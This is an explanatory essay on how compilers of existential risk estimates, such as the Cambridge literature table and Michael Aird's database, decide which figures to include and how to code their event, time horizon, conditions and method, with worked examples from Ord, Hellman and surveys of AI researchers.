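# Inclusion and coding choices in compilations of existential risk estimates

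## What a compilation of existential risk estimates is and what its maker must decide

A compilation of existential risk estimates is a table or database of the probabilities other people have given for human extinction and comparable disasters. Each entry, usually one row, records one probability, who gave it and when, the event it concerns, and the date by which the event would happen. To compare methods of producing such estimates, SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox compiled a table of them from the literature for *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (2019). Michael Aird, then a researcher at Convergence Analysis, announced a larger collection in *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020) and invited readers to add to it. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of artificial intelligence, keeps a table for AI alone, *Quantitative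 Estimates of AI Risk*. Wikipedia lists the probabilities that well-known people give for an AI catastrophe, informally called P(doom).

Most of the numbers in these tables are not comparable. One may be the probability that every human being dies by 2100, the next the probability of an irreversible collapse at any time, and another the risk in a single year. Before adding a number, the compiler has to decide whether the statement counts as an estimate (the inclusion rule, which compilers often leave unstated) and how to turn a sentence from a book or an interview into the table's fields (the coding).

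### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

Human extinction means that no humans are left. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential, such as an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or an endless tyranny. A global catastrophe is very large worldwide harm from which humanity may recover. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, loosely define it as 100 million deaths.

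How much hangs on the choice between global catastrophe and extinction is easy to see in a survey from 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked people at an Oxford conference for their best guess at the chance, before 2100, that various hazards would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone. Some of the median answers:

| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
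|---|---|---|---|
| Single biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |

Across each row, the hazard, respondents and deadline stay the same and only the event changes. For a natural pandemic, the estimate for extinction is a hundredth of the estimate for a billion deaths. For superintelligent AI, the two estimates are equal, presumably because the respondents thought an AI that could kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone. So no fixed factor converts one kind of estimate into the other, and if a compiler records a global catastrophe estimate as an extinction estimate, nobody can later correct the error by scaling.

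Estimates of extinction and existential catastrophe can differ just as widely. AI Impacts reproduces a list of scenarios for this century by the forecaster Peter Wildeford. He gave 13% to a rogue AI that becomes a singleton, meaning a single power with no rival, and only 1% to a rogue AI that kills everybody. With the other bad AI outcomes on his list (a human group seizing the world through AI, or a future built on the abuse of animals or digital minds), his existential risk from AI comes to about 25%, but the scenarios that end in extinction total only 1.2%. Wildeford has since revised his figures, but a compiler could fairly report either of these totals as his chance of "AI doom".

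The label "existential risk" also does not settle which event someone means. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use it, loosely, for total extinction. Beard and colleagues use it for extinction, civilisational collapse and any major catastrophe commonly associated with these. A figure can change meaning when it passes between such usages. The cosmologist Martin Rees wrote in 2003 that the odds of our present civilisation surviving the century were no better than fifty-fifty, and Aird (2020) records his estimate in those terms. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report Rees as thinking that humanity has about a 50% chance of going extinct, which is a much grimmer claim.

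### One estimate, field by field

The best-known estimate of existential risk comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* put the total risk over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. Three fields of its entry in a compilation are simple to fill in, because the estimator is Ord, the date is 2020 and the source is the book.

The event in Ord's estimate is existential catastrophe, which includes futures in which people are still alive. The time horizon runs to 2120, which is not the same as "this century". In the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* (2020), Ord speaks more loosely of the chance that "we don't get through the next hundred years". The 80,000 Hours introduction to its interview with him, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, gives his figure as a 1 in 6 chance of "being extinguished this century". A later podcast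 page, The Generalist's *existential risk and the future of humanity toby ord*, gives the same odds for a civilisation-ending catastrophe this century. A compiler who worked from either of these two pages instead of the book would record the wrong event and the wrong horizon.

The condition field is empty because Ord's figure is an unconditional estimate, the probability that the disaster happens, all things considered. A conditional estimate is the probability that it happens if something else, such as a nuclear war, happens first. An unconditional estimate for the next century still depends on an assumption about how hard people will work to prevent the disaster. Beard and colleagues generally assume, for the assessments they review, that people go on reducing risk about as much as they did when the estimate was made. They suspect that this overstates future risk, though economic development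 could also make the world more fragile.

A compiler must also decide what form to record each number in. Ord gave the total risk as 1 in 6. Aird converted everything in his database into percentages, so he entered it as about 17% and kept "1 in 6" in brackets. That is careful, but 17% still looks more precise than 1 in 6. Ord asked readers not to treat his figures as objective or precise, since they were meant to show the right order of magnitude, and said each could easily be three times higher or lower. For the total, that means a range from 1 in 18 to 1 in 2. Aird copied the warning about orders of magnitude into his notes column, where someone who sorts or averages the number column will not see it.

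Ord's figure is a personal judgement, though an unusually well-informed one, and Aird's sheet has no field for how an estimate was made. It does have fields for whether Aird had properly read the source himself and whether the Cambridge table already included the estimate.

### The compiler's decisions

Ord meant to give an estimate, but the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, is a harder case. It used an extinction probability of 0.1% a year in setting its discount rate, the rate at which economists shrink future benefits relative to present ones. Over a century that compounds to 9.5%. Beard and colleagues discuss Stern among the individual judgements on the probability of extinction. Aird left the figure out and explained in the sheet that nobody had meant it as an estimate. Aird's choice seems better, since a modelling assumption commits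 its user to very little. But people do cite Stern as a source for the probability of extinction, so the explanation is as important as the decision to omit the figure. Without it, they wouldn't know why the figure was missing.

Offhand estimates, given without a derivation, raise a similar difficulty. A compiler who leaves them out may lose the only figure some people have ever offered, but one who includes them gives a guess made during an interview the same space in the table as a number someone spent years on. AI Impacts includes them and warns that many of the people in its table had called their numbers provisional, quick and dirty, or liable to change from day to day.

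People also revise their estimates, so a compiler must decide whether to keep the old ones. Replacing an old estimate keeps the table current but hides the revision. If the compiler keeps both, readers can see the change, but an average of the table may count the same person twice. AI Impacts keeps both and adds a column headed "Most Recent?", which readers can use to avoid double counting.

Readers can mistake a conditional estimate for an estimate of the overall risk. For one of their biological risk figures, Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the yearly chance that research on potentially pandemic pathogens would cause a pandemic between 0.016% and 0.8%. They then assumed that any such pandemic had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to an existential catastrophe, a number they called somewhat arbitrary. Multiplying the two gives an annual risk between 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ and 8 × 10⁻⁷. A compiler could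 record any of these numbers, but only the product is the probability of the catastrophe itself.

Aird's entry for this estimate, in a copy of the sheet from May 2020, does use the product, but it gives the upper end as 8 × 10⁻⁵, which is a hundred times too high. The entry also includes a guess that the figure concerns natural pandemics, although Millett and Snyder-Beattie derived it from laboratory research. Aird had written "No" in the column for whether he had properly read the source. That column is useful because it shows readers which rows to check first.

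The remaining choice is whether to add a method tag, a field that records how the estimator got the number. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge notes that the Cambridge table gave the methodology and evidence alongside each estimate, and Aird referred readers to that table for such detail. His rows for total risk are an example of where a tag would help. Ord's 17% by 2120 is close to the 2008 survey's 19% by 2100 and to the 0.2% a year in a 2016 paper by Simpson, which is about 18% over a century. Ord's figure is a philosopher's judgement, the survey's is the median of a conference questionnaire, and Simpson's comes from the doomsday argument, which infers how long humanity will last from our own place in its history. Simpson's wording also refers to global catastrophic risk, so even the event may differ. A reader who saw only the figures would think three independent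 sources had converged, but knowing the methods makes the agreement look much more like luck.

### One survey, cited for twelve years

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute explains in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* that estimates are scarce because the worst catastrophes have never happened, so their frequency can't be calculated from past events. For over a decade, people relied on an Oxford survey instead.

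Sandberg and Bostrom ran it informally at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference of 17–20 July 2008, and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, published the results. The respondents were mainly academic experts on one or another of the risks. How many of them answered, the report does not state, although its appendix plots their individual answers. The headline is a median of 19% for human extinction before 2100. (Whether the figures for single hazards share that deadline later became a matter of dispute between compilers.)

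Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to treat these results with caution. They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and counting those as zeros could only have lowered the medians or left them unchanged. They also warned of unpacking bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more likely after the ways it could happen are spelled out. A questionnaire that takes people through a list of disasters invites this bias.

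Later sources cited the 19% anyway. The forum post *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?* lists four sources its writer found when looking for support for a personal figure of 10%: the 2008 survey, the Stern Review, a 2018 Vox article and a 2016 report on global catastrophic risks. The Vox article cited the survey, and the 2016 report cited the survey and Stern, so all four relied on one questionnaire and one discount rate. The writer found this support pretty weak.

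The survey was useful to Millett and Snyder-Beattie because its respondents directly estimated the probability of extinction from a pandemic. But they judged the answers highly subjective and unreliable. The survey did not adjust for response bias, the possibility that people who answered differ from those who did not, and its respondents had no calibration training, which teaches people to match their stated confidence to how often they are right. So Millett and Snyder-Beattie also built other models, and the results differed widely. The survey's 2% for an engineered pandemic, spread over the years to 2100, is about 0.02% a year, some 270 to 14,000 times the annual risk they derived from pathogen research. The survey could still be right, since the research model covers only one route to disaster. They also called their models conservative because the models rest on historical data and leave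 out the technology that would create most of the future risk. But the gap does show that a reader learns little from one estimate without the others.

Aird argued for compiling estimates because people who know only a few have less to go on in choosing which risks to work on, and they anchor on the numbers they happen to have seen. They may also get caught in an information cascade, where each person adopts a view because others seem to hold it. The 2008 survey was one informal poll, already twelve years old when he made his compilation, and he believed it had influenced his own choice of career. He expected Ord's figures to have a similar influence, perhaps for another dozen years. He did not think the estimates he compiled were good, since many were quick guesses and most came from people already worried about extinction, who were likely to lean towards pessimism. He hoped that a wide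 range of estimates would anchor readers in different directions, so that the effects would partly cancel. He also offered a blank spreadsheet so that readers could write down their own numbers before looking at anyone else's.

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that errors cancel. Errors cancel when they are independent, and Aird warns on the front sheet of the database that these are unlikely to be independent, since many of the estimators had probably seen each other's numbers or talked at length. Ord, for example, worked at the institute that had run the 2008 survey. If most contributors lean the same way, adding more of them makes the shared lean look like a consensus. Giving people better information is still a good reason to compile estimates, provided the table shows where each number came from.

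The compilations build on one another. According to CSER, Beard, Rowe and Fox compiled the Cambridge table between 2017 and 2020, and it appeared as a supporting review with their paper in *Futures*. Aird posted his database on 15 April 2020 and was still updating it in May 2023. It combined the Cambridge estimates with others, including Ord's, which came out too late for the Cambridge table, and figures from informal sources such as 80,000 Hours articles. AI Impacts drew heavily on Aird's database for its own table. Aird's entries also went into Metaforecast, a search engine for forecasts, as Nuño Sempere noted in a comment under *Questions on databases of AI Risk estimates* (2022).

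## The Cambridge literature table, which records how each figure was made

Beard and colleagues built the Cambridge table for a paper about methods, so they noted where each probability came from. The paper went online in December 2019 and appeared in a 2020 issue of *Futures*.

### How the compilers searched, and what they counted

Two of the three compilers, Rowe and Beard, describe the search in an earlier draft, *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (2018). They started from three catalogues: a 2015 list of resources on existential risk by the security writer Bruce Schneier, the bibliography of a 2015 report on global risks by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, and an early version of the Doomsday Database, a semi-automated system for finding relevant publications. Then they followed citations and asked colleagues.

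The draft has 32 entries under 11 headings. In the *Futures* paper, Beard and colleagues counted 67 claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They added solar storms, supernovae and particle colliders, and a group of estimates for the total risk of extinction, which the draft had no heading for.

These totals exceed the number of works, because the compilers numbered a work separately for each hazard it covered. The 2008 Oxford survey is sources 9, 19, 30, 41 and 56, and Pamlin and Armstrong's report supplied ten of the draft's 32 entries. Beard and colleagues write that 45% of their 66 sources, or about 30, rely at least partly on subjective opinion, but five of those 30 are presumably the Oxford survey.

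### Three entries

Each entry in the draft gives a source, a probability and a methodology. The methodology is free text, ranging from a single phrase to most of a page.

One of the shortest entries is for a 2004 paper on asteroids by the planetary scientist Clark Chapman. The entry lists the probability as a 1 × 10⁻⁷ annual chance of an extinction-level impact, followed by a quotation from the paper, "1 in 100,000 chance". The two numbers agree only if the quoted one covers a century, which the reader has to work out. The methodology is listed as "Probability estimate from expert opinion".

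The entry for a survey of AI researchers by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom is more useful, because readers can use its methodology field to correct an error in its probability field. In the probability field, Rowe and Beard give a mean probability of 18% that human-level machine intelligence would lead to extinction. In the methodology field, they report that 170 of the 550 people approached answered, and they reproduce the question, which told respondents to assume that such a machine would exist at some point and asked them to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes. The worst outcome was "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The 18% is therefore conditional on such a machine existing, refers to existential catastrophe instead of extinction, and has no deadline.

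The longest of the three is for a 2008 paper by the engineer Martin Hellman, who estimated the yearly chance that a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis would end in a third world war. He multiplied four numbers:

| Step | Probability | Where Hellman got it |
|---|---|---|
| An event occurs that could start such a crisis | 0.06 a year | Three such events in 50 years |
| The event becomes a full crisis | 1/3 | One of those three did |
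| Someone uses a nuclear weapon in the crisis | 0.1 to 0.5 | Estimates by people involved in the 1962 crisis |
| That use leads to full-scale nuclear war | 0.1 to 0.5 | Personal estimates by President Kennedy and Robert McNamara, his defence secretary |

The product is between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. Rowe and Beard also record two choices Hellman made that the result doesn't show. He left out the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Yom Kippur War of 1973 because he did not want to seem alarmist. He also raised the bottom of the range for the third step from 0.01, the participants' lowest estimate, to 0.1, because they had made their estimates before the West knew about Soviet battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba.

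A separate entry gives Hellman's 2011 figure of 10% for a nuclear war in the next century. Rowe and Beard explain it as the lower bound from 2008, used out of context. That explanation doesn't quite work, because the low ends of the four steps give only about 2% over a century. A reader can find this discrepancy from the two entries alone because the table records how each figure was made.

### Ten kinds of method

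For the paper, Beard and colleagues sorted the available methods into ten kinds.

| Method | How it yields a number | Hazards it had covered by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical approaches | Argument from our own place in history, such as the doomsday argument | Total risk |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Past frequencies, or a few simple probabilities multiplied together | Volcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, space weather, particle physics, asteroids |
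| Fault trees | A diagram of the ways a failure can arise, with a probability at each branch | Nuclear war, AI |
| Bayesian networks | A similar diagram in which the probabilities can depend on one another | None |
| Adapted large-scale models | Existing climate, epidemic or astronomical models applied to extreme cases | Pandemics, climate change, asteroids |
| Individual opinion | One person's judgement | Total risk, climate change, asteroids, nuclear war |
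| Opinion surveys | The median or mean of many people's judgements | AI, nuclear war, total risk |
| Weighted aggregation | An average in which some people's judgements count for more | None |
| Enhanced solicitation | Trained or carefully questioned experts, who may compare reasons and revise | Pandemics, nuclear war, total risk |
| Prediction markets | Trades or forecasts by many participants | Total risk |

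Two of the ten methods had never produced an estimate of existential risk, so the table classifies the methods people could use, and the compilers then fitted the estimates they had found into it. The categories had also changed since the 2018 draft, which listed eight methods and had no category for the doomsday argument.

Sorting the figures took some judgement. Hellman's calculation is classed as a toy model because it multiplies a chain of probabilities. But the last two probabilities are the opinions of politicians and officials, and they account for nearly all the uncertainty in the result. A reader who saw it labelled "toy model" would probably think it rested on more data than it does.

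The classification of Pamlin and Armstrong's figures changed most between the draft and the paper. In the draft, Rowe and Beard describe the method as expert opinion, gathered through a literature review and two workshops. In the paper, Beard and colleagues discuss the same report under enhanced solicitation, though they note that it did not use several rounds of estimation and elsewhere criticize its method for establishing probabilities as not transparent. Both descriptions are defensible, but "enhanced solicitation" sounds much more reliable.

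### Why the compilers collected hazards

CSER defines a hazard as something with the potential to cause harm. A hazard causes harm only if there is also a vulnerability (something it can damage) and an exposure (a way of reaching it). An asteroid on a collision course is a hazard, but whether it ends civilisation depends on things like food stocks, which the table mostly leaves out. CSER explains that researchers in the field had mainly studied hazards, and that keeping to them made it clearer which probability each estimate concerned.

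In his published reply to the paper, Seth Baum expressed the probability of an existential catastrophe from some event as the probability of the event times the probability that, if it happens, the harm is bad enough to count as one. Many of the table's entries give only the probability of the event.

That lets in a great deal that isn't an estimate of existential risk at all. From the draft:

- a 4% chance of a pandemic in any year, from about ten influenza pandemics in 250 years
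- a 1 in 63,000 chance that one particular asteroid, 2013 TV135, would hit the Earth with the energy of 3,200 megatons of TNT
- a volcanic eruption of the largest class, with a 75% chance of happening within a million years
- a return period of about 50,000 years for an eruption that could cause a "volcanic winter"
- a 61% chance that there would have been a nuclear war in the first 66 years of the nuclear age

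The last of these is a statement about the past. Another entry, under climate change, is a 5% chance that warming stays *below* 2°C by 2100. Someone skimming the numbers would take it for a small risk of something bad, but the bad outcome has a 95% chance.

Beard and colleagues warn that the severity of some events is still to be determined. Rowe and Beard begin several sections of the draft with a caution, noting that only some nuclear wars would cause a nuclear winter and that only a very small share of asteroid impacts would be existential risks. But these cautions are lost when someone copies a single row.

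Pamlin and Armstrong's entries give two probabilities for most hazards. The first is the chance of an "infinite threshold" event, which could set off a chain leading to collapse and then to something worse. The second is the chance of "infinite impact", meaning that everyone dies, or that civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers. For nuclear war in the next 100 years the probabilities are 5% and 0.005%, and for a global pandemic they are 5% and 0.0001%. By these estimates, the two hazards are equally likely to reach the threshold, but nuclear war is fifty times as likely to have infinite impact.

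CSER says the database has since expanded to include conditional estimates (Baum's second factor), such as the chance that a full-scale nuclear war would end human potential.

### What the table leaves out

Beard and colleagues explain three omissions in their notes. Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel, who evaluated methods for estimating existential risk in 2013, gave a numerical example but clearly meant it as an illustration. A paper by James Miller and D. Felton expressed its estimate in terms of the number of civilisations in our neighbourhood that have reached our level of development, but never assigned that number a value. Baum and two co-authors modelled every important route to nuclear war but did not calculate an overall probability. We can infer most of an inclusion rule from these omissions: the source must arrive at a number, and its author must have meant the number seriously.

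The Stern Review's extinction figure fits the second half of that rule poorly, but the compilers included it. The draft lists it under climate change as a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the century, with a note that it isn't about climate change. Rowe and Beard add that Stern chose a figure his audience would not think too low, aiming for agreement rather than prediction. Aird left the figure out, but a compiler with a methodology field can include a doubtful number and explain it there.

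The Cambridge table includes few informal sources, though nobody seems to have decided to exclude them. Aird (2020) recorded whether each estimate he collected was already in the table. He answered no for articles that 80,000 Hours published in 2016 and 2017, David Denkenberger's 2018 online model of the damage from nuclear war, and a 2014 YouTube interview in which Stuart Armstrong put the chance of humanity not surviving AI at somewhere between a third and a half. The table does have an AI estimate from Armstrong, 0–10% over the next 100 years, because he co-wrote the 2015 report it came from. The two estimates may not be of the same event, and he said in the interview that his number fluctuated a lot. Even so, someone who read only the table would think he was much less worried about AI.

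The compilers sometimes used informal material when they came across it. Source 16, a superforecaster estimate of the chance of nuclear war, comes from unpublished data that the researcher Carl Shulman had mentioned on the forum post *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*. Source 10 is a question on Metaculus, a forecasting site. Such sources therefore seem to be scarce because the search began with catalogues of literature.

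### What a reader can do with the method field

The most valuable use is to find out which estimates depend on each other. The draft's entry for a 2013 study of accidental war between the United States and Russia, by Anthony Barrett and colleagues, gives a 90% confidence range of 0.001% to 7% a year. The study took its assumed rate of crises from Hellman, using his one crisis in 50 years as the most likely value and his three possible events as the upper limit. So three of the draft's five entries on nuclear war start from Hellman's count. The only listed source for Pamlin and Armstrong's figure for unknown risks is the 2008 survey, and their AI figure draws on the same survey and on a blog post with its comments. Informal sources with no entries of their own can still affect the table in this way.

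The field also lets a reader see why two estimates differ. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the pandemic risk from laboratory research on dangerous influenza strains. They used a record of four accidental infections in fewer than 2,044 laboratory-years to put the chance of an infection at 0.2% a year for each laboratory, then multiplied this by the chance that the infection would spread. The result was 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year. The virologist Ron Fouchier redid the calculation for modern laboratories and got no more than 3 × 10⁻¹² per person-year. Beard and colleagues note that the two results differ by over seven orders of magnitude, although both come from the same toy model.

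A method tag alone would make these two estimates look equally well founded, but the draft's longer notes show how they differ. Fouchier reduced the risk for each additional safety measure, and for at least one he wrote that he did not know the size of the improvement and assumed a factor of ten. Readers can disagree with that assumption, but the tag "toy model" would not tell them about it.

Many entries contain little about how the figure was made, because the estimators didn't explain it and a compiler can't supply the explanation afterwards. Rowe and Beard write that the precise methodology is not clear for the asteroid 2013 TV135, and that the author gave no source for the 50,000-year return period for eruptions. Beard and colleagues blame such gaps on estimators' concern for their reputations, since setting out their reasoning exposes it to criticism and admitting uncertainty makes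 them look less credible.

Responding to the paper for GCRI, Baum observed that decision-makers are often less interested in the numbers than in the analysis behind them and what they can learn from it. That is a good argument for keeping the detail in entries like Hellman's, where a diplomat can see four separate places to intervene, and it suggests that a two-word tag would be of little use to such a reader. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, replied that the context in which someone makes an estimate affects which kinds of claim are appropriate. Rowe and Beard's 2018 draft already had a version of this idea, distinguishing numbers meant for prediction, for ranking priorities, and for giving people a figure they can agree on. They described an estimate's purpose in the methodology text where they thought it mattered, as with Stern, but didn't give it a separate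 field.

### Where Aird read the sources differently

Aird drew on the table for his own database but questioned two of its readings, the first of which was of the 2008 survey. Beside his rows for AI, pandemics, nanotechnology and nuclear war, he quotes a statement in the Cambridge appendix that "no time frame was given" for these predictions. He thought this was wrong because of the wording of the survey report, but said he wasn't certain.

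Sandberg and Bostrom's deadline of 2100 applies to the single hazards as well as the total. The Cambridge compilers once read it that way too. In the 2018 draft, Rowe and Beard give the AI figure as 5% before 2100, and a footnote gives the same deadline for nuclear war and nanotechnology. It's not clear how the deadline dropped out of the table. The survey's label for the total includes the words "prior to 2100", so perhaps someone checking the rows saw the date there and missed it for the others. The loss matters because 5% between 2008 and 2100 is about 0.06% a year, while 5% with no deadline can't be converted to a yearly rate or compared with Ord's figures for the next hundred years.

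Simpson's estimate is harder to settle. Aird quotes him as summing up the outlook for the next hundred years as "a global catastrophic risk of 0.2% per year". Beard and colleagues' paper gives this as a 20% probability that we will not survive the next century, multiplying 0.2% by 100 without compounding. That is a statement about extinction, but Aird pointed out that the quotation is about global catastrophic risk.

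Aird is right about Simpson's wording, but the Cambridge reading fits the argument better. The doomsday argument concerns how much of human history is still to come, or how many of the people who will ever live have yet to be born. A disaster that killed a billion people and left the rest to recover would hardly change either quantity, so a risk derived from the argument has to be something close to the risk of extinction, whatever Simpson called it. An ideal entry would have his phrase in the event field and this inference in a note. Neither table uses method tags to help work out which event an estimate refers to.

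A different doomsday estimate has a coding problem that Aird did not mention. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott argued in 1993 that humanity would probably last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. The Cambridge appendix, as Aird quotes it, gives a 5% probability that humanity will end before that range or "thrive beyond" it. Aird put the 5% in his section on total risk, although half of it is the chance that humanity lasts more than 7.8 million years. Beard and colleagues report the relevant half correctly in their main text, as a less than 2.5% chance that we fail to last another 5,100 years.

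Two of Aird's rows from Pamlin and Armstrong also disagree with the 2018 draft, and he doesn't mention it. Rowe and Beard give 0.01% for "infinite impact" from synthetic biology, but Aird gives 0.0001%, the same figure as in his row for global pandemics directly above. They give the climate estimate a horizon of 200 years, and he gives it 100. The errors could have arisen in the published appendix or in copying from it. Aird marked both rows "No" in the column for whether he had properly read the source.

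## The community database: separating conditional from unconditional estimates

Aird's database has no equivalent of the Cambridge table's methodology field, but it separates events more strictly. The Cambridge table lists the chance of an asteroid impact alongside the chance of human extinction, whereas Aird's database sorts estimates into sheets by the event they describe. The chance of a nuclear war goes on one sheet, the chance that such a war would end humanity's potential goes on another, and only the chance that both happen goes on the main sheet.

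### How Aird runs the database

Aird asks readers to suggest new estimates or point out misreadings in comments. He checks the comments and copies the relevant ones into the sheet himself, so what goes in depends on his judgement. CSER's *Key concepts* says, somewhat loosely, that anyone can add to the spreadsheet, but CSER also names Aird as its reviewer and curator.

In September 2020, for example, a reader, Pablo Stafforini, posted an aggregate forecast of when human-level AI would arrive, with a median date of January 2047. Aird kept it out of the spreadsheet because it wasn't directly an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. Yet the database includes Ord's 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity in the next hundred years, which isn't one either. The difference seems to be that Ord used his 50% to explain an estimate of existential risk.

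A copy dated 20 May 2020 shows how the database was laid out. An unnamed person has altered it, adding columns for yearly rates and quality weights, so it isn't a perfect guide to Aird's own version. Behind the front sheet it has four more:

- estimates of extinction or existential catastrophe, or of how much a risk reduces the value of the future (the main sheet)
- conditional estimates, such as the chance of existential catastrophe if a nuclear war occurs
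- estimates of less extreme outcomes, such as a nuclear war or a disaster that kills over a billion people
- sources whose numbers the database leaves out, usually with a reason

The main sheet has more than sixty rows in this copy, while the sheets for conditional estimates and less extreme outcomes have six each. Most of what the Cambridge compilers collected on asteroids and volcanoes is therefore missing. Aird explained in a reply to a comment that he had left out the Cambridge table's return periods (one event every so many years) mainly because they typically concerned events such as an impact of a certain size, which might not cause an existential catastrophe. The sheet for less extreme outcomes lists the numbers of the relevant Cambridge entries instead of copying them.

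The list of omitted sources shows readers which way the omissions skew the main sheet. It includes a survey of 395 people in the United States, whose median answers were a 1% chance of human extinction within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500. The stated reason for omitting it is a lack of special interest in the general public's estimates. That is reasonable, but the public's 5% is much lower than Ord's 17% or the 2008 survey's 19%, so leaving it out makes the main sheet look more pessimistic.

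Aird's rows have eight columns: the estimator, the date, the event, the estimate, the source, "Have I properly read the source myself?", whether the Cambridge table includes the figure, and notes. The two yes-or-no columns are most useful together. In the May 2020 copy, seven of the twelve rows for total risk are marked "No" for having properly read the source and "Yes" for inclusion in the Cambridge table. These figures are second-hand, so Aird's database could repeat any copying errors the Cambridge compilers made.

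Aird sends readers to the Cambridge appendix or the original source for the method behind a figure. Few people will look up every row, and those who don't can miss a lot. For example, the database's row for the 2008 Oxford survey's 19% estimate doesn't mention that the survey had only 13 participants, which is probably the most important fact for deciding how much weight to give the estimate. Aird gives that number in a footnote to his post, citing the Cambridge appendix.

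Aird last updated the database on 1 May 2023. By then he had built a separate database of nuclear risk estimates, and he thought this one could use the same improvements. In December 2021 he invited someone to make an improved copy, suggested that he could probably pay for really good work, and promised to replace his links with links to the new version. The front sheet still carries a version of that invitation. People still use Aird's version. The forum's list of posts linking to it includes one from 11 July 2026 on thresholds for funding work on existential risk.

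### Ord's estimates on three sheets

Ord's figures illustrate the sorting rule most clearly because he explained how two of them break down. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, published in March 2020, he divided his 10% for unaligned AI into two questions. He put the chance that people develop something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50%. If they do, he thought there was an 80% chance that humanity comes through the transition in charge of its future. Multiplying the 50% by the remaining 20% gives his 10%.

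He treated nuclear war the same way, with a 5% chance of a full-scale war in the next century and a 2% chance that it would be the end of human potential. The product is 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. The database spreads these six numbers over three sheets:

| Hazard | Less extreme outcomes | Conditional estimates | Main sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 50%: something more intelligent than humanity | 20%: humanity loses control of its future, if that happens | 10% |
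| Nuclear war | 5%: a full-scale war | 2%: the end of human potential, if that happens | 0.1% |

The arrival of superhuman AI fits oddly in the "Less extreme outcomes" sheet because it is not a disaster in itself, but no other sheet suits it better.

Breaking an estimate down this way lets readers see where they disagree with it. Ord thought his 50% was in line with surveys of both AI experts and the public, and that anyone with a wildly different number should explain why. He had less evidence for the 20%. His main reason was that the people working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems share our values, find it extremely difficult and are "not that hopeful about it". Someone who accepted the 20% but thought superhuman AI was nearly certain this century would put the risk at almost 20%, about double Ord's estimate.

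For nuclear war, Ord seems to have changed his mind about the conditional part of the estimate. Before researching his book, he had expected the risk to be higher. He was most struck that researchers now working on nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities would cause, don't suggest that it could cause human extinction. He also found it hard to see why civilisation would collapse in a place like New Zealand. His remaining worry was mostly about possibilities nobody has modelled, since people had lived with nuclear weapons for decades before anyone thought of nuclear winter, and future arsenals might be far larger.

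The main sheet shows none of this. Its rows for Ord's 10% and 0.1% have no notes, and the interview passages that explain them are on the other two sheets, beside the numbers he multiplied. A reader who sees the 0.1% could work out where it comes from by finding the 2%, but has no reason to look for it because the rows aren't linked.

### Did two surveys of AI researchers ask the same question?

Ord stated his conditions, so his estimates are easy to classify as conditional or unconditional. To classify a survey estimate, the compiler has to know what the questionnaire told respondents to assume.

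Müller and Bostrom's survey estimate of an 18% chance of an extremely bad outcome is on the conditional sheet. It clearly belongs there, because respondents were told to assume that human-level machine intelligence will exist. Aird took this detail from Beard and colleagues, and the May 2020 copy has "No" in the column for whether he had properly read Müller and Bostrom's paper. He could sort the figure correctly because Beard and colleagues had recorded how the estimate was obtained.

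The main sheet, which lists the unconditional estimates, includes a 2017 survey of researchers who had published at two machine learning conferences. Respondents gave a median probability of 5% that high-level machine intelligence would have an "extremely bad (e.g. extinction)" long-run impact on humanity.

The 5% also looks like a conditional estimate, from a question very similar to Müller and Bostrom's, so the conditional sheet seems the better place for it. It would belong on the unconditional sheet only if respondents were estimating the chance that people build such a machine *and* that the result is extremely bad. The row's wording suggests they weren't, since it is hard to judge the long-run impact of a machine without supposing that the machine exists. The row doesn't reproduce the 2017 question, so the database alone can't settle the matter.

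The separation could easily lead someone who had just read Ord's explanation to take 18% and 5% as the conditional and unconditional versions of the same estimate. Dividing 5% by 18% would then imply that AI researchers see only about a 28% chance of human-level AI ever existing. Neither figure supports this, and Ord's impression was that the typical expert gave about 50% for this century alone.

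At least part of the gap between 18% and 5% could come from the choice of average. Müller and Bostrom's figure is a mean, which a few very high answers can raise a lot, while the 2017 figure is a median, which they would hardly change. The difference can be large. In another row of the database, predictions of human extinction by 2100 on the forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 1% and a mean of 8% in July 2019. The two surveys also labelled the worst outcome differently, as "existential catastrophe" in one and "e.g. extinction" in the other. If they had reported the same average for the same outcome, their results might agree fairly well.

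The choice of sheet also affects comparisons with Ord. On the main sheet, the 2017 respondents' estimate of AI risk seems to be half of his. If their 5% is conditional, it has to be multiplied by the chance that the machine is built within the hundred years his estimate covers. Using his 50% for that chance gives 2.5%, a quarter of his estimate.

### Conditions without a column

The database has no column for what an estimate is conditional on. The condition is included in the event description, so two rows under the same heading on the conditional sheet can depend on quite different conditions.

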